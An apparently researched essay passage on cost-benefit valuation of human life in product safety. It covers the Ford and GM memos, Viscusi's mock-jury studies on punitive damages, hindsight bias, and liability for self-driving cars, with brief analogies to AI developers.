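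The reaction is especially strong when the product was meant to protect people. In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff studied betrayal aversion, the tendency to choose a less protective option to avoid a tiny chance that the safety product itself will cause harm. Suppose one airbag leaves a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash, while another leaves a 1% chance plus a one-in-10,000 chance that the airbag itself kills the driver. In 10,000 such crashes, 200 people would die with the first airbag and 101 with the second, but someone with a strong aversion to betrayal might still choose the first.

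In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005), Koehler and Gershoff defend this attitude against the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had included it among the moral rules of thumb that can lead people astray. Other experiments suggest that the feeling extends beyond safety products. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found that people were generally less willing to take a risk that depended on another person's trustworthiness than one that depended on chance, even with the same odds and payoffs. *What you don’t know won’t hurt you* cautions that a general dislike of losses could explain part of such differences.

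Sunstein's side has the stronger argument about the airbags, because rejecting the second airbag avoids one betrayal but results in 99 additional deaths. A developer can still give betrayal some extra weight without rejecting that airbag. The pharmacy fix becomes worth its cost if a death caused by the agent counts for at least 1.4 times the official figure, whereas rejecting the airbag would require counting the one death it causes as worse than 100 others.

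Developers may also underestimate how betrayed their users will feel. Koehler and Gershoff found that betrayal aversion was weaker when people chose for someone else, as developers do. It was also weaker when the product merely failed to act. Users might therefore forgive a backup program that missed a file more readily than one that deleted it.

### What the different views have in common

All of these views give the developer reasons to tell people about the fault. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis want customers to choose with full information, and contractualists want a policy that the developer can justify to each person. On Viscusi's account of defects, people who know about a fault can at least protect themselves from it.

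Endörfer also cites Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a safer policy would bring a similar benefit. This principle supports cheap precautions. In the version of the example where only 10,000 patients are in danger, a pharmacist could check their prescriptions by hand. With 12 prescriptions a year for each patient, at $5 a check, this would cost $600,000. If it prevented even one of the ten deaths, the benefit would be more than 20 times the cost. The developer might then never need the $200 million fix.

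The views also allow special protection for people who never agreed to the risk, though supporters of cost-benefit analysis would want to know what that protection costs. The pharmacy could let patients choose a human pharmacist. A coding agent could ask before changing folders that contain other people's records, and its developer could promise to compensate anyone whose records the agent destroyed, even if they had never used it.

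## What happened when car makers wrote the calculation down, and when one stopped?

In 1973, staff at Ford and General Motors (GM) worked out on paper whether preventing deaths in car fires was worth the cost. Both companies valued a death at $200,000, and both papers later became notorious. Four decades later, GM recalled cars with a deadly fault it had known about for years. It had apparently never estimated how many people the fault would kill.

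### Ford's $11 change

Two Ford employees, E. F. Grush and C. S. Saunby, considered a design change that would cost $11 a vehicle and reduce fuel leaks and fires. Viscusi reproduces their figures.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Vehicle fires prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
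| Total benefit | | | $49.6 million |
| Cars changed | 11 million | $11 | $121 million |
| Light trucks changed | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| Total cost | | | $137.5 million |

The cost was almost three times the benefit, so by the Hand formula Ford could leave the design alone. But that result depended on the dollar value assigned to each death. With the other figures unchanged, fixing the design would be worth the cost if each death were valued at more than about $690,000. If the value of an injury rose in the same proportion, the break-even point would be about $570,000 per death.

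According to Viscusi, the $200,000 came from typical court awards for a death. Viscusi's own estimate of the value of a statistical life is $7 million in 2000 dollars, or roughly $1.8 million in 1973 prices. At that value, preventing the 180 deaths would have been worth $324 million. Americans had lower incomes in 1973 and would have paid less for safety, but the fix would still have been worth its cost unless the right figure was less than half of $1.8 million. In fairness to Grush and Saunby, economists were only beginning to estimate such values from wages in the 1970s.

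### A memo about a different danger

The memo became famous in 1977, when Mother Jones printed its figures as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). The same year, the magazine's *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of selling a small, cheap car, the Pinto, that it knew could catch fire when hit from behind. It claimed that Ford's engineers had found the fault in crash tests, but that the company went ahead because it had already set up the factory machinery. Stuart Speiser, a trial lawyer, called the memo "the most remarkable document ever produced in an American lawsuit". In the popular version of the story, Ford used the memo to decide that letting customers burn would cost less than fixing the Pinto.

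That version is wrong, as the law professor Gary Schwartz showed in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, on which Viscusi draws. The memo was about fires after rollovers, not after rear-end collisions. Ford prepared it because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, was considering a new rule. The heading Mother Jones printed above the figures named the rollover test.

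The numbers and dates don't fit the legend either. The memo covered 12.5 million vehicles, more than the 1.4 million that Ford later recalled over the Pinto's fuel tank. The car in the best-known Pinto lawsuit left the factory in October 1971 and burned in May 1972, the year before the memo.

### The Pinto trial

The lawsuit shows that Ford did weigh the Pinto's safety against cost, but in other documents. According to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), Lilly Gray was driving on a freeway with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw when her six-month-old Pinto stalled. A car that had braked to about 28–37 miles per hour hit it from behind. The impact pushed the fuel tank onto a metal edge or a bolt that punctured it, and the car filled with flames. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw survived with severe burns over his whole body and lost parts of several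 fingers and his left ear.

Ford had put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a collision. In Ford's own tests, the tank leaked at 21 miles per hour. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash testing, testified that top managers knew this and went ahead to save money.

A report for a meeting in April 1971 supported Copp's account. It recommended that Ford wait until 1976, instead of 1974, to fit its cars with either a rubber bladder inside the tank or a padded cover called a "flak suit". These cost $4 to $8 a car, and the delay would save $20.9 million. The court's description of the report includes no estimate of how many people would burn in the meantime. In that respect the report was worse than the rollover memo, which did count the deaths.

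Viscusi writes that the rollover memo was also used in court to make Ford look callous. But the appeal court relied on the crash tests, Copp's testimony and the decision to delay the fixes to explain why the jury could find malice. Ford would have had trouble defending itself even if it had never put a dollar value on a life.

A calculation for the Pinto itself might well have favoured a fix. In *Road Kill*, an article for the legal newspaper Daily Journal, Anderson puts the number of deaths from Pinto fuel-tank fires at 27. At $200,000 each, preventing all of them would have been worth $5.4 million, and a $4 flak suit for 1.4 million cars would have cost $5.6 million. Adding the injuries of survivors like Grimshaw would probably have made the benefit exceed the cost, even at Ford's low value for a death. At $1.8 million a death, preventing four deaths would have justified the flak suit.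 No single fix would have stopped every fire, though, and witnesses disagreed about whether the more expensive bladder was practical at the time.

In 1978, the jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensatory damages and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge gave him a choice between accepting $3.5 million in punitive damages and a new trial. The Court of Appeal upheld that reduction in 1981.

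Ford had argued that the judge's definition of malice could cover almost any design decision, because a safer design is nearly always possible. The appeal court agreed that the test should be whether Ford consciously disregarded a probable injury, not just a possible one. But it found the wording harmless, because the judge had told jurors that Ford didn't have to build the safest possible car. Grimshaw's side had also argued that the crash tests made injuries virtually certain.

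Ford agreed to recall the Pinto in June 1978, after an NHTSA investigation. According to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), the company fitted a longer filler pipe, a new seal for the fuel cap and a plastic shield to protect the tank from the bolts. The court in Grimshaw's case had heard that such a shield would have cost $2.35 a car in the original design.

Figures Schwartz collected suggest that the Pinto was not an unusually deadly car overall. Each year it had 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire per million cars, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all cars. In 1975 and 1976, its total death rate was below the average for cars of its size. But its rate of deaths in rear-end collisions with fire was about 22% higher than that of other small cars. That comparison is rough because it includes the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no rear fuel tank to rupture, and some Pintos that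 already had the improvements.

The plan to save $20.9 million came up again in a Georgia case about another Ford model, the Mustang II. Terri Stubblefield was in the back seat of one when a car going about 60 miles per hour hit it from behind and set it on fire. She died, and the jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages. Another Ford document in the case called a $2 million difference in cost "marginal". Viscusi points out that economists use the word to mean "additional", but anyone else would probably take it to mean "trivial".

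### GM's $2.20 a car

In GM's memo, Edward Ivey estimated that at most 650 to 1,000 people a year died in accidents with fuel-fed fires in which their bodies burned. At $200,000 a death, the cost came to about $2.40 for each GM car on the road and $2.20 for each new one. The new-car figure equals $11 million, for 55 deaths, divided by five million cars. Ivey concluded that preventing every such fire would be worth about $2.20 per new car to GM. He added that "a human fatality is really beyond value, subjectively", and that no car with flammable fuel could avoid every fire.

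The calculation probably had a second mistake, besides the low value it put on a death. Ivey's figures imply about 12 deaths a year per million cars on the road and 11 deaths per million new cars. Because the first rate is annual and the second is so close to it, the $2.20 almost certainly covers only one year of a new car's life. But a safer fuel tank protects people for as long as the car is in use. Over ten years, the benefit would be about $22 a car, even at $200,000 a death.

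The memo first hurt GM badly in a case about its pickup trucks, which had fuel tanks mounted outside the frame. A drunk driver hit the side of a truck driven by a man named Moseley, who survived the impact but died in the fire. In 1993, a Georgia jury awarded $4 million in compensatory damages and $101 million in punitive damages. Viscusi reports that the jurors kept telling journalists that GM "knew". They had calculated the punitive damages as $20 a truck, plus $1 million as an "exclamation point".

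An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1994. That December, the government settled its own investigation of the same design. According to NHTSA's *Motor vehicle safety standards*, GM agreed to contribute more than $51.3 million to safety projects, including research on fires after crashes. That was just over half of what the jury had awarded over a single death.

The memo came up again in a 1999 California trial. Patricia Anderson had stopped or was slowing for a red light in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, with her four children and a family friend, when a speeding drunk driver hit the car from behind. All six were severely burned. The jury awarded them $107.6 million in compensatory damages and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror, Carl Vangelisti, told a reporter, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

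Anderson's lawyers argued that GM could have removed the danger by moving the tank nine inches further from the bumper, at a cost of $8.59 a car. That was about four times the benefit in Ivey's memo. Viscusi repeated the calculation with a value of $7 million per death:

55 deaths × $7 million ÷ 5 million cars = $77 a car

By this measure, the benefit was nine times the cost. This assumes that moving the tank would have prevented all 55 deaths, which somewhat favors Anderson's side, but the change would have been worth making if it had prevented just seven. The $7 million is also in 2000 dollars, and Ivey was writing in 1973. In 1973 dollars it is $1.8 million, which reduces the benefit to about $20 a car, still more than twice the cost. If the 55 deaths cover only one year, the benefit was several times higher.

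### What became of the awards

Chrysler faced a similar case over a door latch. Sergio Jimenez's mother ran a red light in her Dodge minivan, and the boy, who wasn't wearing a seat belt, was thrown out through the rear door and died. A stronger latch would have cost Chrysler $100,000 for new tools and 50 cents a vehicle. Even if a death is valued at $200,000, a 50-cent part is worth fitting if it saves one life in every 400,000 vehicles. The family's lawyers said that Chrysler had compared the cost of admitting the problem, including bad publicity and lost sales, with the cost of fighting lawsuits over the deaths. If so, it was counting losses to itself that were unrelated to the price of a latch. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages.

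The companies paid far less than the headlines suggested.

| Case | Punitive damages awarded by the jury | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Grimshaw v. Ford, 1978 | $125 million | The judge cut them to $3.5 million, and the appeal court agreed |
| Stubblefield v. Ford | $8 million | The appeal court upheld them in 1984 |
| Moseley v. GM, 1993 | $101 million | The appeal court overturned the verdict in 1994 |
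| Jimenez v. Chrysler, 1997 | $250 million | The appeal court overturned them in 2001 |
| Anderson v. GM, 1999 | $4.8 billion | The judge cut them to about $1 billion |

Of these five, only the smallest award survived in full. In another case, over a seat-belt part, an appeal court threw out punitive damages against Ford because NHTSA had found similar parts acceptable. But people remember the original figures. The law firm Horvitz & Levy (2010) corrected a Los Angeles Times story that claimed, almost 30 years after the appeal, that a court had ordered Ford to pay Grimshaw $125 million.

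Viscusi counts ten punitive awards of $100 million or more against American car makers in injury cases. In five of them, the company's own risk analysis was a large part of the case against it. This doesn't show that the analyses caused the awards, since a company that studied a danger and didn't fix it may have behaved badly in other ways. The other five awards, including one for $153 million over a parking brake that failed to hold a truck on a hill, show that a company can face a verdict this large without such a document. Experiments can test whether jurors punish the calculation itself, because they can change the company's analysis and keep everything else the same.

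### The 90-cent ignition switch

By the 2000s, GM seems to have stopped making such calculations, or at least keeping them. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars could slip from "run" to "off" while the car was moving. This cut engine power and could prevent the airbags from inflating in a crash.

In 2005, a GM engineering manager told colleagues that a better switch would cost 90 cents a car, plus $400,000 for production machinery. For the 2.2 million cars that GM eventually recalled over the switch, the total would have been about $2.4 million, roughly a quarter of the $9.1 million at which the government then valued one statistical life. By 2007, when many of the cars were already on the road, GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, and it didn't begin one until February 2014.

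Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, gave Congress the $100 million figure, but GM has never published an estimate of the harm a recall would have prevented. Viscusi found no sign of one in the 315-page report that GM commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas. As far as anyone can tell, GM never calculated P × L, only B.

The harm from the defect, which the calculation left out, is easy to estimate afterwards. GM at first attributed 13 deaths to the switch. At $9.1 million each, those deaths come to $118 million, more than the cost of the recall even without counting injuries or damaged cars.

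That result is closer than it looks, because the recall had to prevent 11 deaths to be worth its cost, and a recall in 2007 couldn't have saved anyone who had already died. But the count of 13 deaths was far too low. The fund GM set up to compensate victims eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths, worth $1.13 billion at the same value per death. A recall would have been worthwhile if it had prevented one in 11 of them. GM couldn't have known the final count in 2007, but it could have asked its engineers for a range and found that the decision depended on whether the switch would kill more or fewer than 11 people.

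NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the most the law allowed, for failing to report the defect. That was about a third of what GM had expected a recall to cost, so if GM had paid nothing else, the delay would have saved it money. Viscusi argues that the penalty should also have reflected GM's chance of not being caught, because the company had settled some claims confidentially. If that chance was 90%, the right penalty for 13 deaths was about $1.2 billion. In 2015, GM agreed to pay another $900 million to end a federal criminal investigation.

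### Did the verdicts teach GM to write less?

GM had told its staff to be careful about what they wrote. In one confidential memo, it asked them to stick to engineering results and facts and to avoid "judgment words". These included "deathtrap", "powder keg" and "you're toast", but also "defect", "dangerous", "problem" and "safety". Another memo, for employees who drove company cars, listed "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" among the comments that didn't help solve problems.

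Some of this is good advice. An engineer who writes that the engine cut out at 60 miles per hour tells colleagues more than one who writes "deathtrap". But a company must report a fault to NHTSA if it is a "defect" related to "safety", and an engineer who avoids those words could describe the fault accurately without giving anyone a reason to act on it.

Viscusi suggests that juries punished GM for studying the costs and risks of its designs in detail, and that GM responded by discouraging frank discussion of safety. The order of events fits this explanation, and the memos read as if someone had a future trial in mind. Viscusi calls it a reasonable hypothesis and acknowledges that nobody knows whether fear of lawsuits caused GM's poor safety culture.

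Facts from the Valukas report, several of which Viscusi cites, also support simpler explanations. GM classified the switch problem as one of "convenience" rather than safety. If its engineers thought a stalled car was just a nuisance, they had no reason to estimate deaths, whether or not they worried about lawyers. Viscusi suggests that the pressure to play down danger may have led to the classification, which is possible but hard to prove.

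The affected cars were also cheap and had slim profit margins, so managers had a reason to resist even small costs. This could help explain why GM didn't change the switch, but not why it never estimated the harm. The Pinto was a cheap car too, and Ford wrote many documents about the cost of its fuel tank.

GM was bad at using the information it had. In 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper linked a fatal crash to the switch and sent GM a report, but Valukas found no evidence that anyone there had read it. Fear of creating documents doesn't explain a failure to read someone else's report, unless people preferred not to know what it said.

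Managers also avoided taking responsibility. Barra described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at their neighbours to show that the job was someone else's. A company with these habits could have estimated the deaths accurately and still not fixed the switch.

The verdicts probably explain GM's choice of words better than its failure to fix the switch. Even the link to the words is uncertain, because one banned term was "Corvair-like", after a 1960s GM car with a reputation for being dangerous, so the company's worries about its image may predate Ivey's memo. GM also estimated the cost of a recall in 2007, which is the half of the calculation that a company afraid of seeming to put money before lives would have had most reason to avoid. Better evidence would come from comparing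 GM's safety files before and after the Moseley and Anderson verdicts, or comparing them with the files of car makers that had never lost such a case.

Careful wording did not protect GM, if that was its purpose. NHTSA made the list of banned words public by attaching it to its 2014 settlement with the company.

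## Do juries punish companies for weighing safety against cost?

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested whether jurors punish companies for the cost-benefit calculation itself. He gave 489 jury-eligible adults different versions of the same case. A car maker could have made a vehicle's electrical system safer for $400 a car, or $40 million in all, and prevented ten expected deaths, but it left the design alone. Courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensatory damages, and the company had since changed the design of its new cars. Participants read standard jury instructions on punitive damages, then said whether they would award any and how much.

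In one version, the company did no analysis because it thought there might be some risk but didn't believe it was significant. In another, it valued each death at $800,000, the amount of the court award, which is how Ford and GM had set their own figure. In a third, it used $3 million, NHTSA's figure at the time. The change would have brought $8 million of benefits at the lower value and $30 million at the higher one, and neither was enough to justify it under the Hand formula.

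In a follow-up, Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, gave 206 people two more versions. In one, the company said it had never used the analysis a staff engineer had made. In the other, the company explained that similar analyses had led to stronger doors and better stability controls. This time it had decided that the change would cost customers too much for the added safety, and had made other changes that might save more lives for less money.

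| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued deaths at court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued deaths at the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Made an analysis but ignored it | 89% | $3 million |
| Made an analysis and explained its benefits | 76% | $1 million |

Most participants wanted to punish the company regardless of what it had calculated. The company's calculation mainly affected the size of the penalty, and the company that put the highest value on its customers' lives received the largest one.

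### Larger awards or more of them?

Summaries of the 2000 study disagree about whether the analysis also made punitive damages more common. The working paper's abstract reports that it did, as does Feigenson (2003) in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of a book that reprinted the research. But Viscusi's 2015 article, which goes through the results version by version, reports that valuing deaths at the amount of court awards increased the size of punitive awards without changing their frequency. MacCoun's reply to the 2000 paper, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, also describes the result as larger awards.

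The size of the awards is safer evidence than the share of people who favoured punitive damages. That share was already 85%, so it had little room to rise. Roughly 100 people read each version, so a gap of less than about ten percentage points could easily be chance.

The most encouraging result for companies, the drop from 85% with no analysis to 76% with an explained one, calls for the same caution, because it may be chance and it compares people from two separate studies. The gap between 89% with an ignored analysis and 76% with an explained one is better evidence, because both groups took part in the follow-up. So an explained analysis probably hurts a company less than an ignored one, but it may be no better than having none. The median award was $1 million both with the explained analysis and with none. The geometric mean, an average that gives less weight to enormous awards, was $2.1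 million with the explained analysis and $3.0 million with none.

These amounts would give a company odd incentives. Suppose all ten deaths led to lawsuits, and each family received $800,000 plus the median punitive award. The company that did no analysis would pay $18 million, so leaving the design alone would still be cheaper than spending $40 million to change it. The company that used court awards would pay $43 million, and the one that used the regulator's figure would pay $108 million.

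### Were the mock jurors wrong to punish the company?

Viscusi argues that a company shouldn't owe punitive damages if it used an appropriate value of life and adopted every safety measure worth its cost. The company in the experiment met that test if a death is valued at $3 million. But at Viscusi's own figure of $7 million, the safety change would have brought $70 million of benefits for $40 million, so the company was negligent to leave it out. Negligence alone doesn't justify punitive damages, but the mock jurors disagreed with the economists less than it first appears.

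But they don't seem to have reached that view by comparing costs and benefits. In another version without an analysis, preventing a death would have cost $1 million instead of $4 million. The lower cost hardly changed the response, as 92% favoured punitive damages and the median award was again $1 million. This fits Jaeger's finding that the cost of netting had no significant effect on how people judged a company that owned a cricket field.

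The versions also differed in what the company knew. The company that did no analysis thought the risk was insignificant, whereas the others had worked out that people would die. Punitive damages depend partly on whether a company consciously disregarded a danger, so a juror could reasonably punish the better-informed company more. The median may therefore have risen from $1 million to $3.5 million because the company knew about the deaths, rather than because it put a dollar value on them. To separate the two explanations, Viscusi would have needed a version in which the company predicted ten deaths but never valued them in dollars.

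Knowledge of the deaths can't explain why the median then rose to $10 million, because both companies that put a dollar value on the deaths knew about them. The company that used $3 million also took them more seriously.

### Anchoring

Viscusi attributes the $10 million to anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust it too little. Jurors who want to send a company a message need a figure larger than the value the company placed on a life, so a higher value leads to a higher award. The median award was a little over four times the company's value when that was $800,000, and a little over three times when it was $3 million.

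Other evidence suggests that jurors base punitive damages on whatever numbers are available. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi gave 353 jury-eligible people a formula for calculating the right award. Few got the correct answer. When participants also saw a figure from the victim's lawyer, or press coverage of similar awards, they tended to use that number instead of the formula. In the Malibu case, jurors related their $4.8 billion award to GM's advertising spending and annual profit, neither of which measures the harm caused by the badly placed fuel tank.

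The $10 million may have another explanation. If a company values ten lives at $8 million, its own figures come nowhere near justifying a $40 million change. If it values them at $30 million, they come much closer, and a juror might be angrier that it refused the change over a $10 million difference. Viscusi changed only the value of a life, so the results fit both explanations. Raising the cost of the change along with the value of a life would help distinguish them.

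If anchoring is the main cause, an up-to-date analysis could hurt a company more than an old one. If a company used the transport department's current value of $14.2 million, and jurors still awarded just over three times the company's figure, the award would be about $47 million for a single death. Viscusi thinks a higher value might instead persuade jurors that the company took safety seriously, but these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

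### Hindsight and the person in the courtroom

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more predictable once it has happened. Viscusi thinks this bias makes jurors hostile to risk analyses, because they compare a cheap part with a death they know occurred. The company had to compare the cost of the part for every car with a small chance of death in each.

MacCoun accepts that jurors may make the unfair comparison but doubts that hindsight bias explains Viscusi's results. Everyone in the experiment knew that people had died, so hindsight could help explain why 85% wanted to punish a company that had done no analysis, but not why the awards differed between versions. Viscusi also didn't show that people who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely.

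A related problem is that jurors meet the victim but not the people who benefited from the company's decision. In a case about a passenger hurt when somebody pressed an escalator's stop button, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the injured passenger appears as "a person, not a probability". A less accessible button might have prevented that injury, but it would also have left other people's clothes or fingers caught for longer, and those people were not in court.

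In Viscusi's case, the unseen beneficiaries were 100,000 car buyers who each saved $400 and accepted an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death. At $3 million a life, removing that risk was worth $300 to each buyer, $100 less than they saved. A juror who compares $400 with the death of one driver misses this because the comparison leaves out how unlikely the death was for each buyer.

### A railway accident seen from both sides

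In the best-known experiment on hindsight and punitive damages, Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie asked people about a stretch of track that safety officials had found dangerous. Some participants, who knew of no accident, decided whether the railway should stop using the track. Others learned that a train had derailed and spilled detergent into a river, devastating a trout hatchery, and decided whether the railway should pay punitive damages. In the first group, 33% ruled against the railway, compared with 67% in the second.

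Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, shows that the two groups had different information as well as different viewpoints. Only the group deciding beforehand read that most derailments do little damage, and that a train typically has one tank car of detergent among a hundred or so cars. The other group learned that the railway had already been found negligent, which suggested that it should have foreseen the accident. Lempert argues that the two groups could have answered differently even without hindsight bias.

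The 33% and 67% figures also combined people told to decide as jurors with people told to decide as ordinary citizens. Among those deciding as jurors, the increase was smaller, from 37% to 59%.

Lempert argues that learning from an accident is often sensible, though he doesn't deny that jurors have hindsight bias. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, anyone who had thought such an accident almost impossible should have raised their estimate of the risk. But if a vaccine has caused one serious reaction per 50,000 doses over 20 million doses, we would learn almost nothing from one more reaction, and a juror who then thought the risk was higher would be making a mistake.

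An AI developer could be in either position. If it has reliable counts of wrongful deletions over billions of uses, it is like the vaccine maker and can show jurors that one more deletion barely changes the estimated failure rate. If it estimated the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened, the first occurrence would be good evidence that the estimate was too low. Jurors who said so wouldn't be biased, but that wouldn't prove the developer was reckless when it made the estimate.

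### Taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock offers a different explanation for hostility to risk analyses. He uses the term "taboo trade-off" for a choice between money and something people regard as sacred, such as a life, and "tragic trade-off" for a choice between two sacred things.

In a study from 2000, Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either pay for a boy's liver transplant or spend the $1 million on other hospital needs. People thought worse of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even one who chose to save the boy. When the choice was between two sick children, taking a long time made the administrator look better.

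A written risk analysis proves that a company deliberated at length. If jurors see the analysis as a choice between lives and money, that care could count against the company. The explained version in Viscusi's follow-up was partly a tragic trade-off, because the company had chosen other changes that might save more lives. That version also had the lowest share of people in favour of punitive damages.

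That is only suggestive, because the explanation also mentioned the company's earlier safety improvements and the cost to customers, either of which could have softened the response. If the mention of other lives softened it, only a company that had spent the money on saving other lives could use this defence.

Whether jurors are making a mistake depends on what punitive damages are for. MacCoun suggests that Viscusi's results may show a clash between risk analysts' values and ordinary ideas of blame. Feigenson similarly criticizes the book for judging jurors largely by whether their awards would deter companies efficiently. Punitive damages also exist to punish wrongdoing. Someone who thinks a company shouldn't knowingly trade its customers' lives for savings objects to the cost-benefit analysis on moral grounds, and more training in economics wouldn't necessarily change their mind. But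 that objection is a poor reason to fine a company more for valuing those lives at $3 million than at $800,000.

### How much mock jurors reveal about juries

Viscusi's participants read a short case alone and chose an award that nobody would have to pay. In a real trial, the company's lawyers could call engineers to explain the decision, and 12 jurors might argue for days about the award. Even the railway experiment, which used a 15-minute video, gave participants far less information than a trial would. Lempert thinks such studies provide little evidence of how large these effects are in real verdicts.

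Discussion among jurors might reduce some errors and increase others. MacCoun cites research in which groups were somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals. But Feigenson reports that when mock jurors in the book's experiments deliberated, their punitive awards became larger and more variable. If real juries behave the same way, Viscusi's medians are more likely too low than too high.

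In another of the book's experiments, mock juries considered four real cases in which the courts had ultimately ruled out punitive damages. The juries voted for punitive damages 58% of the time, or 67% excluding juries that couldn't agree. This supports the view that juries award them too readily, at least by judges' standards. But in the real cases the courts made the final decision, as they did with most of the large awards against car makers.

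Companies with a strong interest in the results paid for some of this research. Exxon, which faced a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, helped fund the railway study. After merging with Mobil, it also helped fund the research in the book that reprinted Viscusi's experiment. Exxon cited some of the research it had funded when it appealed the award.

Lempert knew Hastie was an honest and careful researcher, and Hastie readily shared unpublished data for the critique. But Lempert worries that a sponsor can distort the overall picture by choosing which questions to fund, even if each study is sound. These studies look for punitive damages that juries shouldn't have awarded, but don't count cases in which a company deserved to pay punitive damages and the victims never sued or settled for too little. If such cases are common, juries could be too harsh in individual trials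 while companies as a whole still pay too little.

Exxon's funding isn't a good reason to dismiss the experiments, because the criticisms of their design can be checked without knowing who paid. Most of these criticisms also don't undermine Viscusi's main comparison, which was between mock jurors who read about different values of life. Neither group deliberated or saw courtroom evidence, so those omissions can't explain why one group's median was almost three times the other's. But they do leave it uncertain whether the difference would last through a trial.

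### Would judges do better?

Hastie and Viscusi concluded that judges, not juries, should set punitive damages. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges made fewer errors than jury-eligible citizens in assessing damages and were less inclined to think a company should remove every risk. One juror in the Malibu case took that view, complaining that GM hadn't shown the car was as safe as it could have made it.

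The railway experiment gives weaker support for relying on judges. Lempert obtained the separate figures for judges and for people deciding as jurors.

| | Mock jurors | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled against the railway, not knowing of an accident | 37% | 15% |
| Ruled against the railway, knowing of the accident | 59% | 25% |
| Average estimate of the chance of a serious accident, not knowing of one | 37% | 20% |
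| Average estimate of that chance, knowing of the accident | 56% | 36% |

Knowing about the accident raised the mock jurors' estimates by 19 percentage points and the judges' by 16, but the difference between these increases isn't statistically significant. The judges were more favourable to the railway from the start. They may have known more about such risks, or been unusually sympathetic to business, since Hastie and Viscusi recruited them at a course on law and economics. The experiment doesn't show whose estimates were more accurate.

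Better instructions to jurors haven't solved the problem either. In a second experiment in Viscusi's 2002 paper, mock jurors wouldn't or couldn't follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards. Warnings about hindsight bias have mostly failed in laboratory studies, though MacCoun mentions some evidence that defence lawyers can reduce the bias in their closing arguments.

### Self-driving cars in court

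Judges also seem to treat machines differently from people. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave each of 967 trial judges one of two cases about a taxi that hit a pedestrian. Glare from a mirrored building had interfered with either a human driver's vision or a self-driving car's sensors. The same company ran both kinds of taxi, and the judges read that their accident rates were similar.

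In the first case, the pedestrian was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. Judges assigned an average of 52% of the fault to the taxi if it was driving itself and 43% if a person was driving. Under the rules in these judges' states, the pedestrian would get nothing if she was more than half to blame. She would have recovered damages under 67% of the judges' decisions when the taxi drove itself, compared with 51% when a person drove.

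In the second case, the taxi company had accepted full liability, so the judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering. The average award was $330,000 when the taxi was self-driving and $256,000 when a human was driving. The typical (median) award was $100,000 in both. Much of the difference in averages came from extreme awards, including awards of zero. Nine judges awarded nothing when the taxi was self-driving, compared with 21 when a human was driving.

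The bias is modest, and studies of ordinary people suggest it depends on the situation. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe several studies in which people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident. But when a person and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, people tended to blame the machine less. In a mock-jury study about medicine, a doctor who followed an algorithm's advice was less likely to be held liable. Jurors might therefore blame a coding agent less if its user approves each command than if it works alone.

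*Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment in South Korea, should help show when the bias appears. It asked 4,200 adults to act as judges in six traffic accidents each, with either a human driver or a self-driving car at fault. Only some of the self-driving cars had an advanced infrared camera that could help prevent accidents at night. Half the participants first watched a video explaining that liability encourages companies to invest in safety. In March 2026, the researchers added 2,000 people who judged the same accidents without any legal language.

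The researchers finished collecting data that month but hadn't posted results when they last updated the registration. In a pilot with 300 people, they found some bias against self-driving cars in how people assigned fault, but none in damages. Comparing cars with and without the camera may show how people judge a missing precaution, but it won't show how they would judge a company that had considered the camera and decided it cost too much.

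### A real verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash in which a Model S killed a pedestrian. According to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), the jury awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages and another $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Assigning Tesla only a third of the fault fits the research on shared control, but the punitive award was still far larger than any median award in Viscusi's experiments.

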